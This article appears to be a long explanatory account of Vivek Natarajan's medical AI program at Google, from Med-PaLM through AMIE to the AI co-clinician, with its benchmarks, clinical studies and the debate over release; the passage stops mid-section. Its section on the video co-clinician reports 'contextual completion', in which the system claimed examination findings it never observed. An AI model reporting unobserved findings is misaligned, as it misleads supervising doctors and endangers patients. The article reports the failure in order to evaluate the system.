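# Vivek Natarajan's research program on medical AI at Google

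## What is Natarajan trying to build, and what did the first models show?

Vivek Natarajan is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he leads work on AI for medicine and scientific research. According to his official Google Research biography, *Vivek Natarajan*, he was lead researcher on the medical language model Med-PaLM and its successor, Med-PaLM 2. He and Alan Karthikesalingam jointly run Project AMIE, which builds a system for diagnostic conversations, and he also co-led the AI co-scientist project. He has spoken publicly for the teams behind Med-PaLM M, Med-Gemini and the AI co-clinician, which, like the other systems, are the work of large groups.

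The partnership with Karthikesalingam, a vascular surgeon who still practices in Britain's National Health Service, runs through most of this history. Natarajan came to Google from Facebook in 2019, knowing by his own account nothing about medicine. Greg Corrado, a founder of the Google Brain research group, recruited him and introduced the two men. Business Insider's *After seeing Parkinson's take his father, this Googler found a new mission* (2026) describes what followed. In 2021 they saw an early version of PaLM, Google's language model at the time, pick up new tasks from a handful of examples, and over dinner they drafted a proposal for Google Brain's program of risky long-term projects. More than 50 researchers eventually joined. The systems appeared in this order:

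- Med-PaLM (December 2022) answers medical questions in writing.
- Med-PaLM 2 (May 2023) does the same with a stronger base model.
- Med-PaLM M (July 2023) handles medical text, images and genomic data.
- AMIE (January 2024) interviews a patient and proposes diagnoses.
- Med-Gemini (April and May 2024) is a family of medical models based on Google's Gemini.
- The AI co-scientist (February 2025) proposes and ranks research hypotheses.
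- The AI co-clinician (2026) is meant to work alongside a doctor and a patient.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Google's Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM2 with Vivek Natarajan*, a May 2023 podcast interview, Natarajan said he wanted to put a world-class general practitioner in the pocket of billions of people. He described growing up in a part of India where seeing a doctor could mean walking 30 miles in extreme heat or losing a day's wages. His undergraduate project in 2013 was an app called "Ask the Doctor Anytime, Anywhere", which did not work very well. In the interview, he said he expected AI to be a "co-doctor" where doctors are plentiful, bringing information to a physician who decides. Where people have no care at all, he thought it could do something more profound, after validation. In a June 2026 talk reported in Air Street Press' *Accelerating science and medicine with collaborative agents*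 (2026), he called world-class medicine "pretty much a geographic and socioeconomic lottery" and insisted that AI's role was still to augment doctors.

The program took up science later, but Natarajan's motive for including it was older. His father developed Parkinson's disease while Natarajan was studying in the United States, which led him to ask where AI would have the most impact. He settled on medicine and science together. In October 2025, his keynote at a St. Jude symposium was titled *Accelerating science and medicine with AI physician-scientists* (2025). A physician-scientist is a doctor who also does research, so the title combines both aims in one imagined system.

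### Terms

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. It can then answer questions and hold conversations. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for one field or behavior. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for comparing AI systems. The most important one in the early papers is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. An agent is a language model that has a role, a goal and sometimes tools, and acts over many steps. In self-play, copies of a model interact with each other and learn from feedback on the result.

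A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The AMIE studies usually compare the AI with primary care physicians (PCPs), the general doctors whom patients see first. They borrow the format of the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), in which a clinician consults with trained patient actors and assessors score the consultations on set criteria. An expert in the loop is a qualified person who checks or approves what the AI proposes before it takes effect. Triadic care is the team's term for care shared by patient, doctor and AI, with the doctor keeping clinical authority.

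### Med-PaLM and what the exam score hid

PaLM had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and had trained on web pages, books and Wikipedia. Natarajan and his colleagues on the Med-PaLM team started by assuming that the model already contained the necessary medical knowledge, and that they still had to draw it out and teach the model to express it as a clinician would.

The exam result gave this some support. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) tested Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions in general. It answered 67.6% of MedQA questions correctly, more than 17 percentage points above the previous best. A passing score is around 60%. With ordinary prompting, the model scored 60.3%. The other seven points or so came from self-consistency, a method in which the researchers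 drew 11 worked answers to each question and took the most common choice.

The team then gave the same model, Flan-PaLM, 140 questions of the kind people type into a search engine. Clinicians also answered them, and a separate panel of nine clinicians from the US, the UK and India rated all the answers without knowing their source. The results were much less favorable than the exam score, according to the journal version, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023). The panel found 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of the clinicians' answers, and considered 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers potentially harmful.

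Med-PaLM was the attempt to close this gap cheaply, with a method called instruction prompt tuning. It works as follows:

1. Clinicians write model answers to a small number of consumer health questions, and discard the questions for which they cannot produce a good one.
2. The researchers freeze Flan-PaLM, so that none of its 540 billion parameters can change.
3. They place a short string of trainable numbers, the "soft prompt", in front of the ordinary written instructions and the question. These numbers occupy the same mathematical space as the model's representations of words, but they need not correspond to any actual words.
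4. Training adjusts only this prefix, so as to raise the probability that the frozen model gives to each next word of the clinician's answer.

Natarajan said the prefix had about a million parameters, roughly one for every 540,000 in the frozen model, and took a few hours to train. He compared the model's knowledge to a huge library in which the prefix shines a light on the medical section. He said the prefix also teaches the model a style of answering that admits uncertainty. The number of expert examples was tiny. In the same interview he recalled it as "low triple digits", but the 2022 paper by Singhal and colleagues gives 40, which is probably more reliable.

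The ratings changed as follows.

| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| omit important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contain inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| lay raters find helpful | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

On consensus and harm, Med-PaLM and the clinicians were practically level, since a difference of 0.3 points is less than one answer in 140. The fourth row shows that tuning made the model slightly more likely to include wrong material, and left it more than ten times as likely as a clinician to do so. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM had learned to write longer answers, which leave less out but give more room for error. They also concede that only one clinician rated each answer, which is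 weak evidence for judgments as subjective as "potential harm". Overall, they concluded that Med-PaLM remained inferior to clinicians.

The widely cited MedQA score of 67.6% is Flan-PaLM's. Med-PaLM scored 67.2%, so the tuning that greatly improved its long answers barely changed its exam score.

### Med-PaLM 2 and the comparison with physicians

Five months later, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reported 86.5% on MedQA. The team had switched to a new base model, PaLM 2, which was efficient enough to train that they could fine-tune all of its parameters instead of keeping them frozen. The training mixture contained 193,000 exam questions and 64 examples from the consumer question sets, but the team gave those 64 examples a quarter of the total weight in the mixture.

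They also replaced the simple majority vote with a method called ensemble refinement. The model first writes 11 answers to a question, each with an explanation, then receives all 11 along with the original question and writes a refined answer. The researchers repeat this second stage 33 times and take the most common answer. The second stage lets the model use the reasoning in its earlier attempts, whereas a simple vote would count only their conclusions.

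The medical training apparently contributed very little to the exam score. The same paper lists GPT-4-base, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, at 86.1%. Natarajan accepted in 2023 that GPT-4 did about as well on the benchmarks with simple prompting. He based his case for specialization on detailed ratings of factual accuracy, reasoning, bias and harm, where he said the gaps appeared. He also argued by analogy that general models have broad intelligence but still need to go to medical school. A later review, *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain*, similarly credits specialized models with better medical knowledge. This position is reasonable, but the MedQA scores are not evidence for it.

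In another test, physicians compared Med-PaLM 2's answers to 1,066 consumer questions with answers by other physicians, and preferred the model's on eight of nine criteria. They judged its answers to agree better with medical consensus 72.9% of the time. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant information, which had also been a weakness of Med-PaLM's longer answers.

Natarajan himself raised a problem with this comparison. Doctors are usually short of time and get used to writing briefly. The physicians in the study had no time limit and could consult references, but he thought the habit might have persisted. He wanted a further study in which physicians knew how people would use their answers. If raters tend to reward completeness, a model that writes at length has an advantage that has little to do with its medical ability. Natarajan limited his claim to written answers to isolated questions,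 which is what the result supports.

A later pilot used real-world medical questions and added specialists as a tougher standard. The specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of generalist physicians 65% of the time, according to the abstract posted by Google Research, though specialists' own answers were still preferred overall. Both groups of doctors rated the model's answers as safe as physicians' answers. In 2023, Natarajan thought such models were not ready for use without expert oversight. He expected them to help first with tasks where checking is quick, such as drafting a reply that a doctor can edit in two minutes instead of writing in ten.

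### One model for everything, and the retreat from it

Doctors also work with scans, laboratory results and genetic data. The team built Med-PaLM M to test a generalist biomedical model, which uses a single set of weights to handle text, images, genomic data and other medical data. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (July 2023) introduced MultiMedBench, a benchmark of 14 tasks that include answering medical questions, interpreting mammograms and skin images, writing and summarizing radiology reports, and identifying genetic variants. The paper reports that Med-PaLM M's performance was close to or above that of the best specialist models, with no customization for individual tasks.

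In the radiology evaluation, clinicians compared reports on 246 past chest X-rays. They preferred the model's report to the radiologist's in 40.5% of cases in the best result among models of several sizes. The best model averaged 0.25 clinically significant errors per report. This is impressive for a first attempt by a model that also reads genomes, but a hospital would want considerably better results.

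After Med-PaLM M, the team "stepped back" from the single generalist model rather than building a larger one. Natarajan explained in a June 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Doctor Can See You Now*, that they did so once they began to think about deployment. A network with every ability generally has to be large, which makes it slow and expensive to run. Its designers must also decide which data to include and which tasks to favor, and the right choice for one application may be wrong for another. For example, one hospital tool may need quick responses and little reasoning, while another may need to reason over a very long patient record. Natarajan therefore wanted a range of specialized models of different sizes.

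The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, objected that prices were falling fast and that he would happily pay $500 a month for a medical AI that worked. Natarajan, whose stated aim is access for billions, agreed that prices were falling but answered that $500 a month would exclude most people in India and Africa.

There was also a technical reason. Natarajan said the earlier Med-PaLM work had used radiology reports that mentioned patients' previous scans, which a model looking at a single image cannot know about. A later, relatively small model could match larger ones after training on a version of the reports that Harvard researchers had cleaned up, so size had partly made up for poor data. This does not show that a generalist model is impossible, and Natarajan did not claim it was. He regarded the research question as answered and still hoped for shared components, such as one image encoder (the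 part that turns a picture into numbers) for every kind of two-dimensional image.

### Med-Gemini and uncertainty-guided search

Med-Gemini is a set of models for different tasks. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports that the text version scored 91.1% on MedQA, 4.6 points above Med-PaLM 2. It used a new method for deciding when to look up information and what to look up.

Simply attaching a search engine does not work well, according to Khaled Saab, Natarajan's colleague on the project, who described the technique in the 2024 interview. Irrelevant results can mislead the model, and more text gives it more chances to seize on something wrong. The team's procedure narrows the search:

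1. The model generates several answers to the same question.
2. The system compares them. Agreement counts as a sign of confidence, and conflict as a sign of uncertainty.
3. If the answers conflict, the model receives the conflicting responses and writes search queries about the point on which they differ.
4. The system runs the searches and adds the results to the question.
5. The model answers again with this material in front of it.

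If half the answers to a case blamed a drug interaction and half blamed an infection, the search queries would cover only what distinguishes those two explanations. The team also trained the model on examples that included search results and the correct answer, so that it learned to extract the useful parts without relying on everything it retrieved.

Some evidence supported the idea that disagreement among a model's answers signals error. In the Med-PaLM work, Singhal and colleagues had drawn 41 answers per question from Flan-PaLM and withheld the response when too few of them matched. With 45% of the questions withheld, accuracy on the remainder reached 82.5%. But if a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers will match and the method will not trigger a search. Natarajan called the method "maybe not the most optimal" and said he would have preferred a model that states its own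 uncertainty without generating everything several times. He also said that much of the design served to do well on benchmarks.

### The "basilar ganglia" error

A second Med-Gemini paper, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* dates to 6 May 2024, contains an anatomical error. To show what the model could do, the paper presented findings that radiologists had missed. One was an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" on a head CT scan, an infarct being tissue that has died for lack of blood. There is no such structure as the "basilar ganglia"; the term combines the names of the basal ganglia, a brain area that helps control movement, and the basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem.

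Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and told Google. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the company changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without saying so. After Moore complained publicly, it restored the original output with a caption calling "basilar" a common mis-transcription that the model had learned from its training data. A Google spokesperson said the system had found a real abnormality but used an incorrect term for it. The paper still had the error when the Verge article appeared in August 2025. OECD's *Google's Med-Gemini AI Hallucinates Nonexistent Brain Structure in Medical Paper* (2025) classes the error as a hallucination, and Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought a hallucination more likely than a typo.

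Google's explanation of where the word came from is plausible, and a neurologist could probably guess the intended meaning. It is harder to explain how the error reached publication, because the paper had more than 50 authors, medical professionals reviewed it, and the team had chosen this example for display. A radiologist with a long queue of ordinary scans will check each one less carefully. In the same article, Jonathan Chen of Stanford pointed to automation bias, the tendency to stop looking for errors in a system that is usually right.

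An expert reviewing the model's output therefore protects patients only to the extent that they read it carefully. Comparing several answers from the model may not help, because if it learned "basilar" from its training data, as Google believes, it may well write the same word each time. Checking the output against something outside the model, such as a standard list of anatomical terms or an independent reading of the scan, seems more likely to catch this kind of mistake.

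### Exam scores and clinical usefulness

The MedQA figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a 2024 review, already reported a GPT-4 score above 90%, so in 2026 a score in that range does little to distinguish leading models.

Natarajan never put much weight on exam and benchmark scores. In his 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said the licensing-exam result had been good for PR but was not necessarily a good indication of usefulness in the real world. A year later he complained that benchmarks were failing to keep up with what the models could do, and that a 0.6% gain on one of them captured a tiny fraction of a system's abilities. In the 2026 Business Insider profile, he was still arguing that passing a medical exam does not make an AI system a doctor.

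A harder exam could address the complaint that the tests have become too easy, but not the complaint that they measure the wrong task. An exam question comes with the relevant facts already selected by an expert, and usually has one preferred answer. In a clinic, the doctor has to get those facts from the patient, decide what to ask next and which tests to order, and act before everything is certain.

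## How do AMIE and the AI co-clinician conduct a consultation, and how well?

The team built AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, to gather those facts in conversation. A patient might at first say only that she is tired. Dozens of conditions cause tiredness, so the system has to choose each question to help distinguish the likely ones and revise its differential diagnosis after each answer, without losing her goodwill. It also has to judge when it has enough information to stop, and whether anything she has mentioned calls for urgent care.

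### Training on invented patients

The team licensed transcripts of 98,919 in-person visits in the United States for AMIE to learn from. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) write that these were not enough because they covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit, and were full of interruptions, slang, sarcasm and unexplained references. For example, if a patient points to her side and says "it hurts here", the transcript doesn't show where. The setting also differed, because the team designed AMIE for text chat. The recorded visits averaged about 150 turns, while the simulated ones the team later produced averaged 21.

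The team kept the transcripts in the training mixture, together with exam questions and summaries of medical notes. To these it added self-play, in which AMIE took every part. A round goes as follows:

1. For a given condition, a search engine retrieves 60 passages about who gets it, its symptoms and its treatment. PaLM 2 discards the irrelevant ones, and AMIE uses the rest to write a patient profile that includes the correct diagnosis.
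2. A patient agent receives the profile. A doctor agent, which has not seen it, conducts the interview, and a moderator agent decides when the conversation is over.
3. A critic agent, which has the correct diagnosis, comments on the doctor agent's questions, reasoning and manner.
4. The doctor agent interviews the same patient again from the beginning, with the earlier conversation and the criticism in view. It gets two such retries.
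5. The team filters out conversations that failed to reach an accurate differential diagnosis.
6. Fine-tuning on the remaining conversations trains AMIE to predict the next turn from the turns before it, in both the doctor's and the patient's role.
7. The new version of AMIE plays all the parts in the next round.

Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), the original preprint, includes the agents' instructions, so readers can follow an invented patient through a round.

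Suppose the profile describes a 44-year-old bus driver with an underactive thyroid. The patient agent, instructed to answer honestly, reports tiredness and low mood. The doctor agent asks twice about sleep and suggests depression. The critic objects to the repeated question and notes that the doctor agent didn't ask about weight gain or feeling cold. On the second attempt, the doctor agent asks about these, learns that the driver wears a coat in a heated bus, and ranks thyroid disease above depression and anemia. But it ignores a question about whether it is safe to keep driving, and the critic objects again. In the third conversation, the doctor agent answers that question and recommends a thyroid blood test.

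The doctor agent has hindsight when it retries a consultation, but the model is fine-tuned to respond without it. A training example might contain only the driver's opening complaints, and the model must learn to ask about feeling cold based on those alone. This way, criticism of one consultation can improve a later one with a different patient.

The method depends on how well the critic's instructions describe a good consultation, and invented patients vary less than real ones. In further simulations, AMIE handled many patient personalities, but its diagnoses got worse when the patient had low English literacy, a serious weakness in a program meant to reach people who have no doctor.

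AMIE goes through three steps before each reply to a patient. It first summarizes what the patient has reported, updates its differential diagnosis and notes what information is missing. It then drafts a reply, usually with a question about the missing information, and advises emergency care if necessary. Finally, it checks the draft for factual mistakes, repetition and tone.

### The text-chat examination

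Medical schools usually run an OSCE as a circuit of 8 to 12 timed stations. Candidates can be compared fairly because they all see the same patients and the examiner knows the correct diagnosis.

The AMIE team moved this format online. In the 2025 study, actors played patients in 159 scenarios from India, Canada and the UK. Each simulated patient chatted by text once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. After each chat, which lasted up to 20 minutes, AMIE or the physician submitted a differential diagnosis and a plan. Three specialists then rated each case.

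The specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 scoring criteria, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. The specialists found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in made-up information or appropriate referrals. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate, even when only the first diagnosis counted. When any place on the list counted, AMIE had an advantage because it always listed ten conditions, while the doctors averaged about five.

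To find the source of this lead, Tu and colleagues had AMIE make diagnoses from the transcripts of the doctors' chats. According to an automated grader, it did about as well as it had from its own chats, and better than the doctors. AMIE was therefore about as good as the doctors at getting information from patients, and better at interpreting it, which is the part of a consultation most like an exam question.

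Natarajan, a senior author of the study, and his co-authors wrote that the lack of voice and visual cues "may have been an unfair disadvantage to the clinicians". PCPs rarely diagnose patients by live text chat, and those in the study had only two pilot sessions to get used to it. The researchers also suspected that AMIE's longer, more structured replies looked like greater effort and so raised its empathy scores. Natarajan had made a related point about Med-PaLM 2 in 2023, that doctors get used to writing briefly.

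The cases were also unusual. Much of primary care consists of ruling disease out, but only ten scenarios were designed around patients with no new worrying diagnosis. The patients were also played by actors, who were not worried about their own health. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes a later clinic study in which real patients rated AMIE's empathy considerably lower than the actors had.

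### Helping doctors with difficult cases

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested interpretation by itself. Two of 20 clinicians assessed each of 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both first wrote a differential diagnosis unaided. One then revised it using search engines and standard references, while the other could also use AMIE.

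| | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.7% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.4% |
| Clinicians unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |

In another comparison, the top-ten figure for unaided clinicians was 36.1%. AMIE helped clinicians add the right diagnosis to their lists, but their first choice was barely better than with search. More surprisingly, clinicians with AMIE did worse than AMIE alone. They asked it roughly three questions per case and must sometimes have missed or rejected a correct suggestion, so a doctor's review can remove good advice too.

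These cases are diagnostic puzzles, and McDuff and colleagues warn that solving them does not measure a physician's broader competence. The reports also include the relevant facts, so AMIE did not have to interview anyone.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used the records of 107 real patients referred to a Stanford center for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, and one of the two, chosen at random, could read AMIE's assessment and question it. Specialists then compared the results without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE. They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called the rest ties. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones, and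 found important content missing from 17.8% and 37.4%.

The cardiologists reported a probable clinically significant hallucination for seven patients (6.5% of cases). In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the scan report, and withdrew it when the cardiologist asked about it. O'Sullivan and colleagues are somewhat reassured that doctors caught such errors, but the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they missed. AMIE also lacked the test dates, and once concluded that two measurements of heart function contradicted each other when the patient had received treatment between them.

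This trial is better evidence than the puzzle cases because the patients were real and the doctors had their scans. But it used completed records from one hospital. It measured specialists' opinions of the assessments and could not show whether patients would have fared better.

Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation* presented the cardiology work alongside a breast cancer study with less favorable results. In that study, *Exploring Large Language Models for Specialist-level Oncology Care*, Palepu, Mahdavi and colleagues (2024) gave AMIE 50 invented cases without training it specifically for the disease. AMIE fell short of attending (fully qualified) oncologists, though *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?* (2026) describes it as better than very junior trainees. A general medical model apparently has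 some ability in a specialty it wasn't specifically trained for, but 50 written cases cannot establish how it would handle the mix of patients in a cancer clinic.

### Treatment over several visits

After making a diagnosis, a doctor must decide what to do next, and may need to change the plan when test results arrive or a drug fails. For this task, the team split AMIE into two agents. A dialogue agent answers the patient within seconds, using the latest plan from a management agent. The management agent works in the background, taking up to a minute to retrieve clinical guidelines, write four draft plans and merge them into one with references.

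*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared this version of AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios, each consisting of three text-chat visits. Specialists found AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95%, 96% and 98% of cases at the successive visits, compared with 72%, 80% and 81% for the physicians. They also rated AMIE's recommendations precise enough more often than the physicians'. This version would name a drug, dose and duration, where an earlier one might have advised only "an antibiotic".

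The test probably favored AMIE, because the team based the scenarios on British guidelines while the doctors worked in Canada and India. The doctors could consult the guidelines but had less reason to know them from daily practice. But visits that were supposed to be weeks apart took place only a day or two apart, which probably helped the doctors remember their patients.

Liévin and colleagues also found that part of their design may soon be unnecessary. AMIE's added structure clearly improved history-taking with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, but automated scoring showed little or no gain from it with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The elaborate training and division of labor may therefore have compensated for weaknesses in earlier base models.

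### The AI co-clinician on video

Text chat leaves out what a doctor sees and hears. The AI co-clinician holds a spoken conversation over a video call, where long pauses are awkward and it has little time to reason. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) describe a design that again divides the work in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*. The Talker speaks with the patient and responds to what it sees and hears. The Clinical Planner tracks symptoms, possible diagnoses and unfinished tasks, and sends the Talker instructions.

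In one case, the patient first complained of upper back pain. The system guided the patient through the "empty can" test, in which a person raises an arm with the thumb pointing down, and found pain and weakness that suggested a shoulder injury. In another case, it noticed a patient using an inhaler incorrectly and coached them through the proper steps.

The study, published in May 2026, used 20 scenarios and 120 video consultations. Ten resident physicians played the patients and scored each consultation. They met the AI co-clinician, the same system without its Planner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and one of three PCPs. Besides giving general ratings, they filled in a checklist for each case covering seven areas, which gave 140 comparisons between the AI co-clinician and the PCPs. The PCPs did better in 72, the AI co-clinician did better in 19, and they were equal in 49. The AI co-clinician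 matched the PCPs on triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where) but was clearly behind on physical examination, treatment and red flags (signs of possible danger). Removing the Planner lowered its scores in every area.

The AI co-clinician came much closer to the doctors on the general ratings, but it could sound professional throughout a consultation and still omit a vital question. In a depression case, for example, it did not properly screen for self-harm. Shah and colleagues argue that general scales designed for medical students can hide such failures. Their argument also applies to the earlier text-chat study, which relied heavily on general scales.

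The system also made an error that the researchers call "contextual completion". It sometimes reported examination findings that it had never observed, because they fitted its expected diagnosis. For instance, it might describe chest sounds when nobody had listened to the chest. This could be especially hard to catch, since a supervising doctor who reads only the summary would see a plausible finding that supports the diagnosis.

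The comparison group was very small, with three doctors from two academic hospitals. The doctors knew the researchers were comparing them with AI, which may have led them to perform better than usual, and the actors knew when they were talking to a human doctor. The actors also had medical training, which may have helped the AI because they could follow its examination instructions more precisely than most patients would.

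A separate evaluation tested the AI co-clinician's written answers to 98 realistic primary care queries. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli announced the project in April 2026 in *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician*. Physicians compared the answers without knowing their source, and preferred the AI co-clinician's to those of an existing clinical AI system by 67 to 26, according to The Decoder. The team also checked for wrong information and important omissions, and DistilINFO reports no critical errors in 97 of the 98 answers. The evaluation compared the AI co-clinician with other AI tools, on a task closer to looking something up than to seeing a patient.

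### The August 2026 video study

Three months after the video results, Natarajan's colleagues at Google reported a much better outcome with another system, AMIE (Video), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Natarajan is not a listed author. The system adds a Perception agent to the Talker and Planner. The Talker processes only the last five seconds of video so that it can answer quickly, while the Perception agent processes a longer stretch and keeps a list of observations, such as a cough in the first minute. The agents also work in parallel. In simulated consultations, this cut the average delay before a reply from 21.4 seconds with the AI co-clinician's design to 2.6 seconds.

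The study compared AMIE (Video) with ten primary care physicians (PCPs) in 100 scenarios, with 15 professional actors playing the patients. Another 20 PCPs evaluated the recordings. AMIE (Video) earned 83% of the points on the case checklists, compared with 68% for the doctors, and put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, compared with 77%. The actors preferred how it assessed and explained their condition. They tended to favor the doctors for rapport and partnership, but the difference was not statistically significant.

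| Case-checklist score | AI co-clinician, May | PCPs, May | AMIE (Video), August | PCPs, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | 51% | 73% | 74% | 47% |
| Treatment | 69% | 88% | 79% | 67% |
| Communication | 75% | 92% | 85% | 68% |

The two studies used different scenarios, checklists and raters, so the difference between the columns is not an exact measure of how much the AI improved. The doctors' scores fell by 21 to 26 points and the AI's rose by 10 to 23, with the doctors' change larger in every row. When they should have been guiding patients through physical tests, the August doctors often asked about symptoms instead, perhaps because they normally examine people in person. AMIE (Video) earned many points by doing tests that the doctors did not attempt. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that further research is needed to show whether those tests are worth a patient's time and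 effort.

The doctors also had to keep their cameras off, to match an AI without a face. This made the comparison more even but took away eye contact and facial expression, which doctors use to build trust. Some of the August result is probably real progress, since the sample was larger and the new design did better than a Talker alone in automated tests. But the system did poorly at recognizing visual signs in those tests, scoring 24% on tremors and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary eye movement that can indicate a neurological problem. In one consultation, an actor playing the patient moved the left knee when the right was needed, and the system did not notice.

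## What does Natarajan think must be shown before patients rely on such systems?

In June 2024, five months after the first AMIE paper, Natarajan told The Cognitive Revolution that when to release such systems was probably the biggest dilemma keeping him up at night. An AI system's mistake, such as examining the wrong knee, could harm a real patient but not an actor in a simulation. He thought the simulated results justified starting tests with patients, but not yet letting patients depend on the system.

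### Testing in stages, like a drug

Natarajan distinguished capability from reliability. AMIE had outscored doctors in text chats with actors, so it was clearly capable of a good consultation. But he said the team did not have enough data to claim that such systems were improving on the standard of care. He gave little weight to viral posts by people who thought ChatGPT had diagnosed them better than their doctors, and he doubted that regulators would give them much weight either. People are less likely to post about being misled by a chatbot, and may not know it happened.

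Natarajan proposed a process modeled on drug development. A company first studies a drug in the laboratory, then tests it in people through phased clinical trials, and sells it only if the results hold up. For medical AI, simulation replaces the laboratory work. Developers then test the system in real clinics, first for safety and then for benefit. If the results are good, they gradually let it do more. Natarajan called the drug process painful and expensive, and hoped that AI would need much less than ten years.

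The early trials need doctors who can immediately notice and correct any dangerous advice AMIE gives a patient, perhaps by phone. Natarajan thought that only the Western world had doctors to spare for this, so the team looked for partners among well-resourced health organizations. He said he came from a part of the world that usually gets new technology late, but that he would still "really personally hate" to see companies dump untested systems there.

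Natarajan also thought careful testing might bring wide access sooner. He said healthcare "moves at the speed of trust" and shortcuts could set the field back by decades. He wasn't sure that most people wanted an AI doctor. His mother knew AI mainly as the automated system that kept her from reaching a human when she called an airline.

### The case against waiting

Nathan Labenz, the interviewer, objected that many people around the world "literally can't do better than AMIE today". AMIE may look unfit for anyone when compared with the care he might get at Stanford, but those people can't get that care. He compared medical AI to self-driving cars, which the public seems unwilling to accept until they are ten times safer than human drivers. He argued that if AMIE is already about as good as a doctor, each year its release is delayed to improve it harms people who have no doctor. He asked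 when releasing it would become a moral obligation, and expected that point to come by 2027.

This objection is serious because a trial records the patients an AI system harms but not those who die because they had no access to it, so a cautious developer doesn't see the harm of waiting. Khaled Saab, Natarajan's colleague, said he had asked much the same question when he joined Google: if anyone can use a general chatbot for free, why not an AI doctor?

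A growing number of patients already use general chatbots such as ChatGPT to research symptoms, understand test results and explore treatments, according to *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026). Holding AMIE back does not protect these patients from untested medical advice, because they get it from products whose makers did not wait for the kind of trials Natarajan wants.

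His reply is strongest where bad advice is worse than none. Suppose a woman with chest pain lives 30 miles from a hospital. She might make the journey if she had no chatbot, but stay at home if a chatbot wrongly told her that she had indigestion. The claim that a chatbot is better than nothing therefore needs evidence too.

An Oxford-led trial gives some reason to doubt that patients can rely on such systems. According to EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*, the researchers gave each of 1,298 UK adults one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, and compared those using language models with those using their usual sources of information. Such models get nearly perfect scores on exam-style questions, but this did not carry over to the decisions of the people using them. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on these assistants' reliability, attributes the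 weakness to the interaction between patient and AI.

The result counts more against general chatbots than against AMIE. Natarajan pointed out in 2024 that a general chatbot normally leaves the user to guide the conversation, whereas the team trained AMIE to guide it. But the trial makes it harder to accept Labenz's assumption that access to a capable model amounts to access to care.

Natarajan did not say how much evidence would be enough, and his sequence of trials does not settle what the system should have to outperform. A trial in a rich hospital compares it with that hospital's doctors, but a system that does worse than they do might still greatly improve on the care available in a remote village. The sequence also leaves the people with the most to gain until last.

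However, testing in poorer countries need not mean dumping. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes another team's system, AI Consult, which makes suggestions based on Kenyan national guidelines. It reads what the clinician enters in the patient's record and marks possible problems green, yellow or red. Clinicians can ignore it, and patients never see it. The clinician already treating the patient provides the oversight, so the trial did not need separate doctors for that. This is a good answer to Natarajan's point about resources, though it doesn't help people who cannot reach a clinician.

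### The first study with real patients

Natarajan's team took its next step at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, between April and November 2025. He was one of five leaders of the study, which Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, first reported in March 2026. *The Lancet* published it in October. It worked as follows:

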